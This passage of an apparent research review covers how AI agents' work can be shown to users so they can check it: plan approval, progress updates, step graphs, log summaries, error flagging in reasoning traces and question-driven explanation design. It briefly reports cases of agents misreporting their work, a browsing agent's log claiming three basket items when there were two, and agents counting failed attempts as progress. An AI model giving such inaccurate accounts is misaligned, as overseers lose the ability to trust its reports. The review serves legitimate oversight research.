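| Criterion | Growth, taking risk or predictability into account | Speed of growth |
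| Resilience reports that ranked the companies on resilience | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Company ranked higher | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Criterion | Less exposure to economic and advertising cycles | Credit ratings |

Either criterion for growth is reasonable. An investor saving for retirement in five years might want steady growth, while a younger one might prefer the faster-growing company. But each would receive a single report, with no sign that the other criterion could have reversed the ranking.

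Someone who saw only the OpenAI agent's searches and sources could probably not have told whether the user had asked about growth or resilience, let alone how the agent had judged either. Its searches overlapped by 43 per cent on average, whether the prompts had the same priority or different ones. Nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings, accounted for 94 per cent of its citations, and it cited all nine under every type of prompt.

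The Anthropic agent's searches were more revealing. In four of its resilience runs, it searched for credit ratings, cited pages that contained them and used them to assess the companies. A user who saw these searches might have objected that a credit rating measures how likely a company is to repay its debts, not how well its business would survive a recession. But the agent cited an average of 35 sources per report, so a user could easily have missed them.

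The criteria did appear in the reports, since Sharma and Suchdev counted only what a report stated explicitly. Some reports also mentioned the other company's strengths. A careful reader could therefore learn that Microsoft came out ahead because its growth was more predictable, but not that the agent had chosen this criterion because the request didn't specify one.

Sharma and Suchdev suggest that an agent could propose its criteria before it starts, let the user change them, and mark in the report which ones the user chose. They did not test this, and they note that reviewing criteria takes time.

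The opposite rankings for growth come from only six reports on one pair of companies, all from the same day. The agents also ran without the extra instructions and tools that a commercial research product may have. In larger tests, each agent might vary its criteria more or less than it did here. But the basic problem would remain, because any agent that ranks companies on "growth" has to decide how to measure it.

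### Three proposed explanations

Jang and Sundar argue that people need fewer routine exchanges with an agent than with a chatbot, but more explanation. Their position paper draws on communication research and contains no new data from users. They start from the idea that people judge a message partly by where they think it comes from. Someone who sees an agent as just a channel for their own instructions may not think to question its decisions. Someone who knows that several agents worked on a task may trust the result too much, because they take agreement among the agents as confirmation or assume each one is a specialist.

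They propose three types of explanation, shown here with the hotel example:

| Type | What it covers | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Action-process | How the system understood the goal, what it planned and did, in what order and why | The agent looked for a central hotel and therefore left out the Harbour |
| Uncertainty | What the system does not know, what it assumes and where it is most likely to be wrong | Two pages give different cancellation deadlines |
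| Coordination | How several agents divided the work, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements | If two agents recommended the Garden, whether both had relied on the same booking site |

Jang and Sundar want users to see the planned steps before the agent starts, so that they can correct a misunderstanding before it becomes hard to fix. Explanations of uncertainty would come during or after the task, because an agent may not know in advance what it will be unsure about. They also want each step labelled with the agent's role. For example, a "curator" has selected information, so the user may want to check its sources. A "co-author" has helped to write something, so the user may want to check that the text still says what they meant.

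The proposal covers much of what the builders in Naik and colleagues' interviews asked for, and coordination explanations would fill a gap because two agents that read the same page can easily agree on the same mistake. It is less clear how the proposal would reveal hidden assumptions. Jang and Sundar include assumptions under uncertainty, but the hotel agent assumed without any uncertainty that visitors want to be in the centre. If it reported only its uncertainties, it would mention the cancellation deadlines and leave out the assumption that led to the wrong hotel.

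Jang and Sundar warn that too much explanation can also overwhelm people, and suggest letting users choose what they see and when. They cite an experiment in which people who could adjust the length and tone of an AI system's answers felt more in control and more satisfied, but the experiment did not test the supervision of agents. The users who asked Anthropic for a setting that shows file names would probably agree with the suggestion, but they already knew what they were missing. The traveller, who doesn't know that the agent rejected a hotel, has no reason to turn on an explanation of why it did.

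### Activity and decisions

Most of what these products display is activity, such as searches, clicks and file reads. To catch the mistakes in this section's examples, users also need to know what the agent assumed, which criteria it chose and what it rejected:

| Task | Activity | What the user also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel | 31 pages opened | A cheaper hotel met the conditions, and the agent rejected it because of its location |
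| Change the payment code | "Read 3 files" | Which part of the business the agent took "payment" to mean |
| Compare two companies on growth | Searches and cited filings | The agent preferred steady growth to fast growth, and the other criterion might have favoured the other company |

An expert can sometimes work out an agent's decision from its activity, as the technology officer did from file names. Most users don't have the knowledge to do this, and a rejected option may leave no visible trace.

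Claude Code has an optional feature, "You should know", that tries to report such decisions. During longer tasks, a second agent rereads the conversation from time to time. It looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a trade-off Claude made without pointing it out, and shows a short note above the input box. The user can ask for an explanation, say that they already knew, dismiss the note or raise it with the main agent. The main agent sees the note only if the user raises it.

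This is closer to what the traveller needed than a list of pages. The second agent could write that the first had left out a cheaper hotel, and the traveller would not have to know what to ask. But the note is a post-hoc explanation, and both agents use the same model. If that model assumes that visitors want a central hotel, the second agent may not notice the assumption when it rereads the conversation. It also can't open files or run searches to check anything. Each check counts towards the user's usage limit or bill, and the feature is off by default, so the people who know least about what an agent might leave out are unlikely to turn it on.

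## Which ways of showing an agent's work help people check it?

People catch more of an agent's mistakes when they can see how its steps fit together and compare those steps with the request and the result. The best evidence for this is one experiment with 20 people. Progress updates make people like and trust an agent more, but it is unclear whether they help people find errors. Users who edit an agent's plan can fix a bad plan, but they can also make a good one worse.

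These designs show users the agent's work at different times. The traveller in the hotel example could have caught the wrong assumption before the agent searched, while it was searching, or after it had recommended the Garden.

### Before the run: a plan to approve

Some agents list the steps they intend to take and wait for the user's approval. Mistakes are easiest to correct at this point, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. If the hotel agent's plan began "Search for refundable hotels in central Lisbon", the traveller could delete "central". But a plan such as "search, compare, recommend" is too vague to check. A plan also can't include what the agent has yet to discover, such as the Garden's two cancellation deadlines.

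*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment on agents as everyday assistants, tested the effects of involving users in planning and step-by-step execution. Users fixed some flawed plans and wrong actions, and their involvement improved the results, especially the accuracy of the execution. But users could also make a good plan worse. Taking part did not significantly change how much they trusted the agent, or how well their trust matched its performance. The paper suggests that people may notice the risks of using an agent only when its plan is fairly poor.

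A user's edits are most likely to help when the user knows something the agent doesn't. The traveller knows where the sister lives, but probably doesn't know any better than the agent how to search a booking site. Asking users about the agent's assumptions may therefore be safer than asking them about its whole plan.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues built an Excel agent called PISTA (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 2026). Before it starts, PISTA shows its planned actions and a list of decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. The user can add, remove or rewrite items. Nine of the 16 people who tried PISTA in an experiment used the list, and several said it had helped them notice discrepancies they would have missed. The experiment tested all of PISTA's features together, so it can't show how much the list contributed. Sharma and Suchdev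 suggested a similar list of criteria for research agents but did not test it.

### During the run: progress updates

Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, compared two versions of a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car. The 45 participants, all from one automotive company, read requests aloud. One request was to drive to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and to stop for charging if the battery would fall below 10 per cent. One version of the assistant announced a planned step or a result about every five seconds. The other displayed "I am planning" and stayed silent until it gave a full answer. Participants tried both versions, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

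Both versions took the same time, 26 or 45 seconds depending on the task, but the one with updates seemed much faster. Kirmayr and colleagues measured each effect by dividing the average difference between each person's two ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. The updates raised perceived speed by 1.01, user experience by 0.54 and trust by 0.38. They also slightly reduced task load, by 0.26, although the researchers had expected an increase.

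This is a good reason to provide updates, but not evidence that they help people check the assistant's work. The researchers had scripted the replies and did not measure whether participants could catch an error. Participants trusted the assistant more when it gave updates, even though it was no more reliable.

An update could help people catch errors, but only if it contains a result or a choice that they could recognise as wrong. A driver who hears "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts" and meant a different Bergheim can speak up straight away, whereas the silent version of the assistant took 33 seconds to begin answering that request. "I am checking your battery" shows only that the assistant is busy.

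In interviews, participants said they wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back for new, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. This would work only if the assistant recognized that a request was ambiguous, which the hotel agent did not do.

### Pausing after each step

An agent can also stop after each step and wait. Before building PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues gave eight people a simpler spreadsheet agent that worked this way. They used it to calculate how much stock a food warehouse should order. After each step, the agent paused, described what it had done in plain words and highlighted the cells it had changed. Participants found this easier to verify than a finished spreadsheet, but the descriptions left several gaps, which PISTA was meant to fill:

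| What users could not find out or do | What PISTA added |
|---|---|
| Learn why the agent chose one option over others | A reason for each step, and a way to ask follow-up questions |
| See how the agent had calculated the new values | The formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills |
| Predict what an edit would change later, or undo it | A new branch of later steps after an edit, with the original kept |
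| Work out which requirements to state at the start | The editable list of decisions |
| Know what to question or what else to try | Suggested questions and edits at each step |

The first participants found very small steps tedious, so PISTA pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and its explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells.

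In the main experiment, 16 people, most of them graduate students, each did two financial tasks. They did one with PISTA and the other with a basic version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Average result | PISTA | Basic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
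| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The paper reports significant differences only for the last two rows. It also reports that people wrote fewer prompts with PISTA than with the basic agent, which averaged 4.00, but it gives the PISTA average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

People could explain more of PISTA's work than of the other agent's, but their spreadsheets were hardly any better. About half the requirements were still unmet at the end with either agent. The small rise in issues found doesn't show that people got better at spotting them, because the count includes issues the tool detected.

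Participants nevertheless said they trusted PISTA more. One said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". This is worrying, since people using PISTA met only 53 per cent of the requirements. However, 16 people are too few to rule out a real improvement in the results, and some participants said they caught things they would otherwise have overlooked. One noticed a decision about conditional formatting only because PISTA walked through it.

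### After the run: a graph of the steps

Developers who use coding agents mostly review the work afterwards instead of watching it. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Trace2Flow, a prototype designed for this kind of review. It turns the log of a finished run into a graph. Each box is a step, such as reading a file or classifying a review, and lines connect each step to the steps whose output it used. The user can open a box to see its inputs, settings and outputs, and can rerun that step.

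Twenty people who used AI agents at least once a week each reviewed two or three finished runs, for a total of 46 sessions. In every session they could see the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final result, in a display modelled on an existing product, Claude Cowork. In half of the sessions they also had the graph. They received a description of the workplace task as well, so they could tell if the prompt itself was wrong. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so everyone given the same task saw the same error.

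Participants correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65 per cent) and 7 of 23 without it (30 per cent), a significant difference. With the graph, they also understood the process better, answering 82 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 57 per cent without the graph. They recalled 94 per cent of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78 per cent without it.

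The sessions without the graph show how little a progress checklist and a finished result may help. But the graph helped much more with some errors than with others:

| Task | What went wrong | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
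| Organise a list of books | The prompt left out the third sheet, for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent read the stored reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

Half of the graph's advantage came from the news task. Excluding that task, participants were right in 10 of 17 sessions with the graph and 6 of 17 without the graph.

### Two errors, one easy to see

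In the book task, the agent was supposed to save all the books to one sheet, the fiction to a second and the non-fiction to a third. The prompt left out the requirement to sort the books by price and didn't mention the third sheet, so the agent wrote only the first two. In the graph, two branches led to steps that wrote to a sheet, and participants who knew the task could see that a third branch was missing. One of them said, "There should be a third branch".

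Four of the six people without the graph also judged this run correctly. The graph made the error easier to see, but it was already fairly visible to anyone who compared the task description with the spreadsheet and counted the sheets.

The error in the review task was much harder to spot. The agent was supposed to add only customer reviews that were not already in the spreadsheet. It read the stored reviews but then added the whole new batch, including the duplicates. A list of its actions would include reading the stored reviews, which might even reassure someone that it had checked for duplicates. The graph showed that the agent had not used what it read to choose which reviews to add, but only two of the six people with the graph judged the run correctly. They had to notice a missing connection between two steps that were both present, and the request did not give a number they could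 check by counting.

A similar graph might have shown the traveller that the agent opened the Garden's own page but didn't use the 72-hour deadline. The graph could only have shown why the agent dropped the Harbour if the agent had filtered the hotels by location as a separate step.

The graph was also little help with the CVs, because it could show that the agent had checked each candidate's location but not that one of the locations was fictional.

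### Comparing several sources of evidence

Wu and colleagues also watched screen recordings to see how people reviewed each run:

| What the participant did | Sessions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No checking that the researchers could observe | 3 | 0 |
| Looked only at the result | 10 | 1 |
| Looked only at the graph | 2 | 0 |
| Looked at the result and the graph separately | 8 | 4 |
| Compared different sources with each other | 23 | 17 |

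Some people compared sources by checking the result against the prompt, or by rerunning a step to see whether it gave the same output. People who looked only at the result often checked that it existed without checking that it was correct. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, "so I assumed it worked".

People compared sources only slightly more often with the graph (13 sessions) than without it (10). But when they did compare, they were right more often with the graph, in 11 of 13 sessions compared with 6 of 10. The graph seems to have given them something useful to compare with. But participants chose how to review each run, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with, or may already have suspected a mistake.

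### Would the graph cause false alarms?

Every run in the experiment contained an error, including the practice run, so a participant who declared every run a failure would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the graph helps people tell good runs from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious. An unfamiliar diagram might well make a correct run look doubtful.

Rejecting correct runs by mistake matters more when an agent is usually right. Suppose that 5 of 100 runs are wrong, and that people with the graph catch 65 per cent of those, as in the experiment. Nobody has measured how often they reject correct runs, but if the rate were 10 per cent, they would reject about three faulty runs and nine or ten correct ones. To measure the rate, researchers would have to show people a mix of correct and faulty runs and report how many of each they accept.

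The graph could also be wrong. Trace2Flow matches the graph's boxes to tool calls in the log, but it uses a language model to infer how the steps connect. The software checks that connected steps exist and have compatible inputs and outputs, but this doesn't guarantee that the graph shows what the agent did. Wu and colleagues refined this process on the same tasks they used in the study. On a new task, a missing line between two steps could mean that the agent made a mistake or that the graph is inaccurate.

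Seventeen of the 20 participants found the graph helpful for reviewing, two saw little added value and one found it more confusing than helpful. For doing a related task, nine preferred editing the graph, six preferred changing the old prompt and five said it depended. Participants succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with a prompt, but the difference was not significant.

### Where to put the sources

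If comparing evidence is important, it should help to put the evidence where people can easily reach it. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested four places for the sources behind a chatbot's answers. Their 372 participants used the chatbot to research a short essay on healthcare, social media regulation or gene editing. Each saw the sources in one of four ways:

| Placement | How the sources appeared | Average reading sessions | Average total reading time |
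|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 4.48 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a box when the user pointed at a citation | 1.22 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In a list below each answer | 2.23 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the text that cited them | 2.61 | 52 seconds |

People with the collapsible list read sources most often, even though it hid the details until they clicked. They may not have checked more, because a hover card already showed the source's title, website and a short extract, which left less need to open the source. Reading times also varied greatly between people.

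The sidebar seems to have encouraged people to check while they wrote. They looked at sources immediately after 52 per cent of their writing actions, compared with 32 per cent with the collapsible list. With hover cards, people more often added a citation and then went straight back to writing.

He and Liu had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar did worse than the collapsible list when the chatbot cited few sources, and better when it cited many. Their figures imply that the difference in the overall score was roughly

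−0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations,

so the sidebar would overtake the list at about 18 citations. The exact point is uncertain because the published figures are rounded. Conversations contained about 26 citations on average. With hover cards, essays became better at evaluating the strength of evidence as citations increased, again compared with the collapsible list. None of the placements significantly changed trust or how transparent people thought the chatbot was.

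This is by far the largest experiment of its kind covered here, but it measured how people used sources in an essay, not whether they caught wrong answers. Participants also had to cite at least four sources. Without that requirement, many might have ignored the sources, as most people did in the experiment with Theta.

### Making long logs readable

A graph or a list of sources can still be too much to read when a run is long. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) organises the logs of a team of agents into three levels. The top level shows each plan and whether its actions succeeded, failed or never started. The middle level summarises the operations within an action, and the bottom level contains the original log.

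Twelve developers each spent up to 20 minutes examining one failed run with DiLLS and up to 20 minutes examining another with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The difference was clearest for poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to find in a log because the plan may be far from the actions that should have followed it. Developers were also more confident in their findings with DiLLS (4.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42 with the log).

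But Sheng and colleagues could not establish which reports were correct. They asked developers for evidence of each failure, but had no list of the actual failures to check the reports against. Some of the additional failures may have been false alarms, in which case the additional confidence was misplaced. The developers did agree more when they used DiLLS. Of the failures reported with DiLLS, 58 per cent were found by all three people who examined the same run, compared with only 20 per cent of those reported with the log. That is encouraging, but the tool had marked the same steps as failed for all three people, so it could have misled them all in the same way.

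People should be able to see the original log as well as a summary, because the summary may repeat the agents' own misjudgments. DiLLS, for example, labels each operation by whether the agents judged that they were making progress. In one developer's case, the agents changed their plan but again found only the web address of an article, not the information they needed from it. They still counted this as progress. The developer became suspicious, looked at the details and concluded that the agents had not taken their earlier attempts into account.

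### Marking errors in a reasoning trace

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a similar tool for reasoning traces. The format of a trace can affect how easily people locate an error, but ReasonDiag also marks sentences that may contain errors. It checks factual claims against web searches and translates reasoning steps into formal logic to test whether they follow from earlier ones. A diagram shows which later steps depend on a suspected error.

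In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace that ended in a wrong answer. She followed a red line back from the answer to a subtraction where the model wrote that it would borrow one from the thousands but didn't reduce the thousands digit. She might have taken much longer to find this error by reading the trace from the beginning.

The automatic checks raise many false alarms. On 13 traces that people had checked sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag found about 80 per cent of the errors, but only about 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. In a trace with ten errors, it would catch 8 and also flag about 18 sentences that were fine. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

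Chen and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms because dismissing one is easier than finding an unflagged error. This is reasonable if the reader knows enough to recognize a false alarm. A reader who doesn't could reject a correct answer because 18 sound sentences were marked in red.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating erroneous steps. No comparison group read the plain trace, so these ratings don't show that the tool made anyone more accurate. ReasonDiag also tests whether the reasoning is correct, not whether it is faithful to how the system reached its answer.

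### Take part or review afterwards?

Sabouri and colleagues compared PISTA with an agent that gave only a summary at the end. They conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better ways of reviewing the finished work are not enough. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't include an agent that provided a good record of its work. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a better record helped people who had taken no part in the decisions.

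Each of these findings comes from a single small study, one with 16 participants and the other with 20. Most participants were young and already used AI regularly. The studies also measured different things, so their figures don't show which approach is better.

Pausing requires someone to be there. If an agent pauses 40 times and the user needs 30 seconds each time, the user spends 20 minutes on it and can't easily do anything else in between. But if the agent doesn't pause, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Wu and colleagues cite research on this trade-off by Jieyu Zhou and others, who found that frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the work, while waiting until the end lets errors accumulate and makes them harder to fix.

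Researchers could compare the two methods directly by giving two groups the same tasks. One group would use an agent that pauses at important decisions, and the other would review a graph of the agent's run afterwards. Some runs would have to be correct, so that the researchers could count how often each group rejected or spoiled good work. They could also count the errors each group caught and the minutes it spent.

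## How should designers decide what to explain, to whom and when?

Designers can start with the questions users need answered, then work out which ones they can answer truthfully from the system's records. For an agent, the records won't cover some questions, but the model can still generate fluent answers to them. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what to show users instead.

### From questions to a design

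Vera Liao, who led the work on the XAI question bank, later turned it into a method. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, describe four steps:

1. Ask users what they would want to know about the system, why they want to know it, and what a good answer would look like.
2. Group the questions, choose which groups matter most, and use people's reasons to set goals for the explanations.
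3. Work with engineers to match each group with a technique that can answer it.
4. Design a display, test it against the goals and revise it.

This order keeps a team from starting with whichever explanation technique is fashionable. One data scientist told the researchers that everyone talks about LIME and SHAP.

In 2020 they tried the process with a team whose system predicted patients' risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions, and the team gave priority to four kinds:

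| Question | People who asked | What the team chose to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient at risk? | 9 | The factors that raised or lowered the prediction most |
| What could reduce the risk? | 6 | The changes that would lower the prediction most |
| What data did the system learn from? | 5 | The data's source, size, patient demographics and gaps |
| When does it work less well? | 4 | How certain the system was about each prediction |

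The first design answered the second question poorly because it suggested changing things that nobody can change, such as a patient's past emergency visits. One participant had asked for plausible, affordable actions, adding, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting unchangeable factors, and the team linked the others to practical steps, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine. Even so, the algorithm's suggestions would lower the predicted risk but not necessarily make the patient healthier.

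The participants' fourth question was which patients the system handled badly. The engineers doubted that a general description would be reliable, so the team showed a confidence level for each prediction instead. This didn't really answer the question, because a system can make wrong predictions with high confidence for exactly those patients. Designers who substitute an easier question in this way should tell users that the original one is still unanswered.

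The published account leaves out the final system and the last round of user research, which were proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether the explanations helped doctors make better decisions.

### What has to change for agents

Liao and colleagues developed this process for systems that give a prediction or recommendation, but an agent makes a series of decisions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that designers should explain the entire run, including why the agent chose one action over others. In the paper's tests, methods such as SHAP could identify behaviour associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what went wrong in a particular run. Checking the run's log against a list of possible faults worked better. One fault, losing track of the state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. A language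 model did the checking, so some of its judgements may be wrong.

The third step changes most. With a prediction model, engineers can often compute an explanation afterwards by running the same model again on the same data. *SimXAI* (2026) turns the question bank into ten functions that a chatbot can call to do this. But web pages change after an agent has read them, and the agent's reason for dropping a hotel may be lost unless the agent records it at the time. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) describes a similar limit for robots, where a language model that answers users' questions from logs can use only what the robot recorded. Designers of agents should therefore collect users' questions before deciding what to record.

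Designers also need to distinguish what happened from the agent's description of it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two. A screenshot of the basket would have been a better record than the agent's text.

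### The hotel booking, question by question

For the hotel agent, a designer who had interviewed travellers might arrive at a list like this:

| The traveller's question | Record that can answer it | When to answer, and in how much detail |
|---|---|---|
| What are you looking for? | A list of criteria the agent writes before it searches | Before the search: one line each, with "central" marked as the agent's addition |
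| What are you doing now? | The action log | During the search: a short status line |
| Where did you look? | The action log | Afterwards: "31 pages", with the list on request |
| Until when can I cancel? | Saved copies of the two pages | Before the traveller confirms: both deadlines, with links |
| Did any other hotel meet my conditions? | The search results in the log, checked against the request | Before the traveller confirms: one sentence naming the Harbour |
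| Why did you leave it out? | At best, a note the agent wrote when it dropped the hotel | On request: one sentence, labelled as the agent's own account |
| Would you have chosen it if location didn't matter? | **None**, unless the agent searches again | On request: an offer to repeat the search |
| What really tipped the choice? | **None** | On request: a statement that the records can't show this |
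| Which hotel suits the purpose of my trip? | **None**, because only the traveller knows about the sister | Before the search: a question to the traveller |

The question about other hotels is especially useful because answering it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of its choice. If the log contains each hotel's price and cancellation terms, ordinary software can list the hotels that met the traveller's stated conditions but the agent did not recommend. The traveller would then see the Harbour even if nobody knew why the agent had dropped it. This wouldn't work for a vague condition such as "somewhere nice". If 200 hotels qualified, the software would have to pick a few, perhaps the cheapest.

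The agent could also have asked about location. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes an instruction for an agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before it acts. The agent must consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any option that fits the request or probably has an unstated preference. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. The hotel agent should have asked under this rule, since two quite different hotels fitted the request, but it would still have had to recognise that the difference might matter. A low threshold could also produce a tiresome number of questions.

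### A traveller, a developer and an auditor

A developer who maintains the agent and an auditor who investigates complaints about it would need different things from the same run:

| | Casual user | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this the right hotel for me? | Why does the agent keep adding "central"? | Did the agent follow its instructions, and who approved the booking? |
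| What to show | The recommendation, the Harbour and the two deadlines | The model's inputs, every search and result, and the reasoning trace if available | A protected log with times, software versions, saved pages and approvals |
| When | Before confirming | During testing or after a failure | Perhaps months later |
| Detail | A few sentences | Everything, with a way to search it and rerun steps | A complete record of this run, and comparable records of many others |

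Naik and colleagues warn that the needs of different audiences can conflict. The detail a developer needs may overwhelm an ordinary user, while a summary written for that user may leave out what a compliance audit requires. It therefore makes sense to keep one detailed record and build views of it for different audiences.

In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.9 per cent wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8 per cent wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed.

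An auditor also needs logs from many bookings, because a single log might show that the agent recommended an expensive central hotel but not whether it does so regularly. These logs may contain travellers' emails and payment details, so the company has to limit who can read them.

### Answers the explanation does not contain

People often don't notice that an explanation can't answer their question. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit. An AI system had given Alex a score of 31. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time:

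- a ranking of the factors that had raised or lowered it
- the smallest changes that would have led to a better result
- curves showing how the score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

All nine tried to work out from the curves which factors had contributed most to Alex's score, but the curves can't show this. A curve's steepness shows how much changing the factor would change the score, not how much the factor's present value contributed to it.

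Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct such mistakes. People tended to keep relying on one and read the others as confirming it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people why their original explanation couldn't support their conclusion.

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that compares each question with a description of what the explanation on screen can and can't show. If the explanation doesn't contain the answer, the chatbot tells the user why and provides another explanation that does.

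In an online experiment, 316 people received either the ranked factors or the curves. Some saw only the explanation and a short note about it, some used a chatbot that just pointed out the explanation's limits, and some used the full Navigator. They all then answered ten questions about new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People recognised this in the following share of cases:

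| Help received beforehand | Ranked factors | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Some of the improvement might have come from users getting into the habit of choosing "cannot tell". The chatbots required people to ask at least ten questions, and 77.5 per cent of their queries went beyond the explanation on screen, so users repeatedly read that it could not provide the answer. But this habit should have lowered their scores on the four questions that the explanation did answer. With the ranked factors, Navigator users scored 80.4 per cent on these, compared with 67.6 per cent for people who saw only the explanation. Navigator users also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may have contributed.

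The results support telling users what an explanation doesn't cover, especially if the interface also directs them to the missing information. When people were only told about the limits, they were still wrong about half the time with the ranked factors and about two-thirds of the time with the curves.

Designers may have no other explanation to offer for what an agent did. If the traveller looks at the list of pages and asks about the Harbour, the interface could reply, "This list shows the pages the agent opened. It does not show why the agent left out a hotel. You can repeat the search without a preference for the centre." Designers can write the first two sentences in advance, because they know what the log contains. With only a general warning that AI can make mistakes, the traveller would not know which question was still unanswered. Nobody in this experiment used an agent, though,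 so the benefit for people who use agents is still a reasonable guess.

Pointing out limits can also lower users' ratings of an explanation. When both groups saw ranked factors, people whose chatbot only pointed out limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people with no chatbot did. A company that relied on such ratings might remove a feature that was helping its users.

### How to tell whether an explanation works

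Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also show why designers need several measures. Their new interface would have looked successful if they had measured only speed and confidence. It listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as the hotel design above would. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster than with the existing display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

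The explanation people prefer is sometimes also the most useful. In an earlier round of the same research, also with 12 people, a summary based on the task's specification was the most popular of three designs, and participants found errors at the highest rate when using it. A flowchart came last on both measures. The graph that Wu and colleagues tested helped people, so the value of a diagram may depend on what it shows. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

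A fuller test would show people a mix of right and wrong results and record the following:

| Measure | What a team might miss without it |
|---|---|
| Share of right answers accepted | People have started to distrust everything |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | People have started to accept everything |
| Whether people can locate the error | They suspect a mistake but can't correct it |
| Time spent | Checking takes longer than doing the task |
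| Confidence when wrong | People feel sure enough to stop checking |

Xuan and colleagues recommend adding questions that the explanation can't answer, to find out whether people recognise its limits. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people may ignore a display they dislike.

### What happens in 1,000 answers

These measures can favour different designs. Suppose that an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and that people accept them at the same rates as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues:

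| | Reasoning traces | Arguments for and against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 900 | 675 (75.0%) | 609.3 (67.7%) | 65.7 fewer |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 54 (54.0%) | 46.9 (46.9%) | 7.1 fewer |

If designers replaced traces with arguments for and against, people would accept about 7 fewer wrong answers but reject about 66 more right ones. False trust would fall only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.1 per cent.

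Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. The arguments are the better choice if

cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ cost of rejecting a right one > 65.7 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 9.

If booking a wrong hotel wastes €60 and rejecting a good one wastes €5 of the traveller's time, the first mistake is 12 times as costly as the second, and the arguments save about €98 over 1,000 bookings. If rejecting a good hotel wastes €10, the first mistake is only 6 times as costly, and the arguments lose about €231. For a drug prescription, accepting a dangerous answer could easily be a hundred times worse than rechecking a safe one.

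The break-even point also depends on how often the system is wrong. It is about 1 when half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, and about 100 when 1 per cent are. Attaching a counter-argument to every answer therefore becomes harder to justify as systems improve, and designers might keep counter-arguments for cases where the stakes are high or there is a particular reason for doubt.

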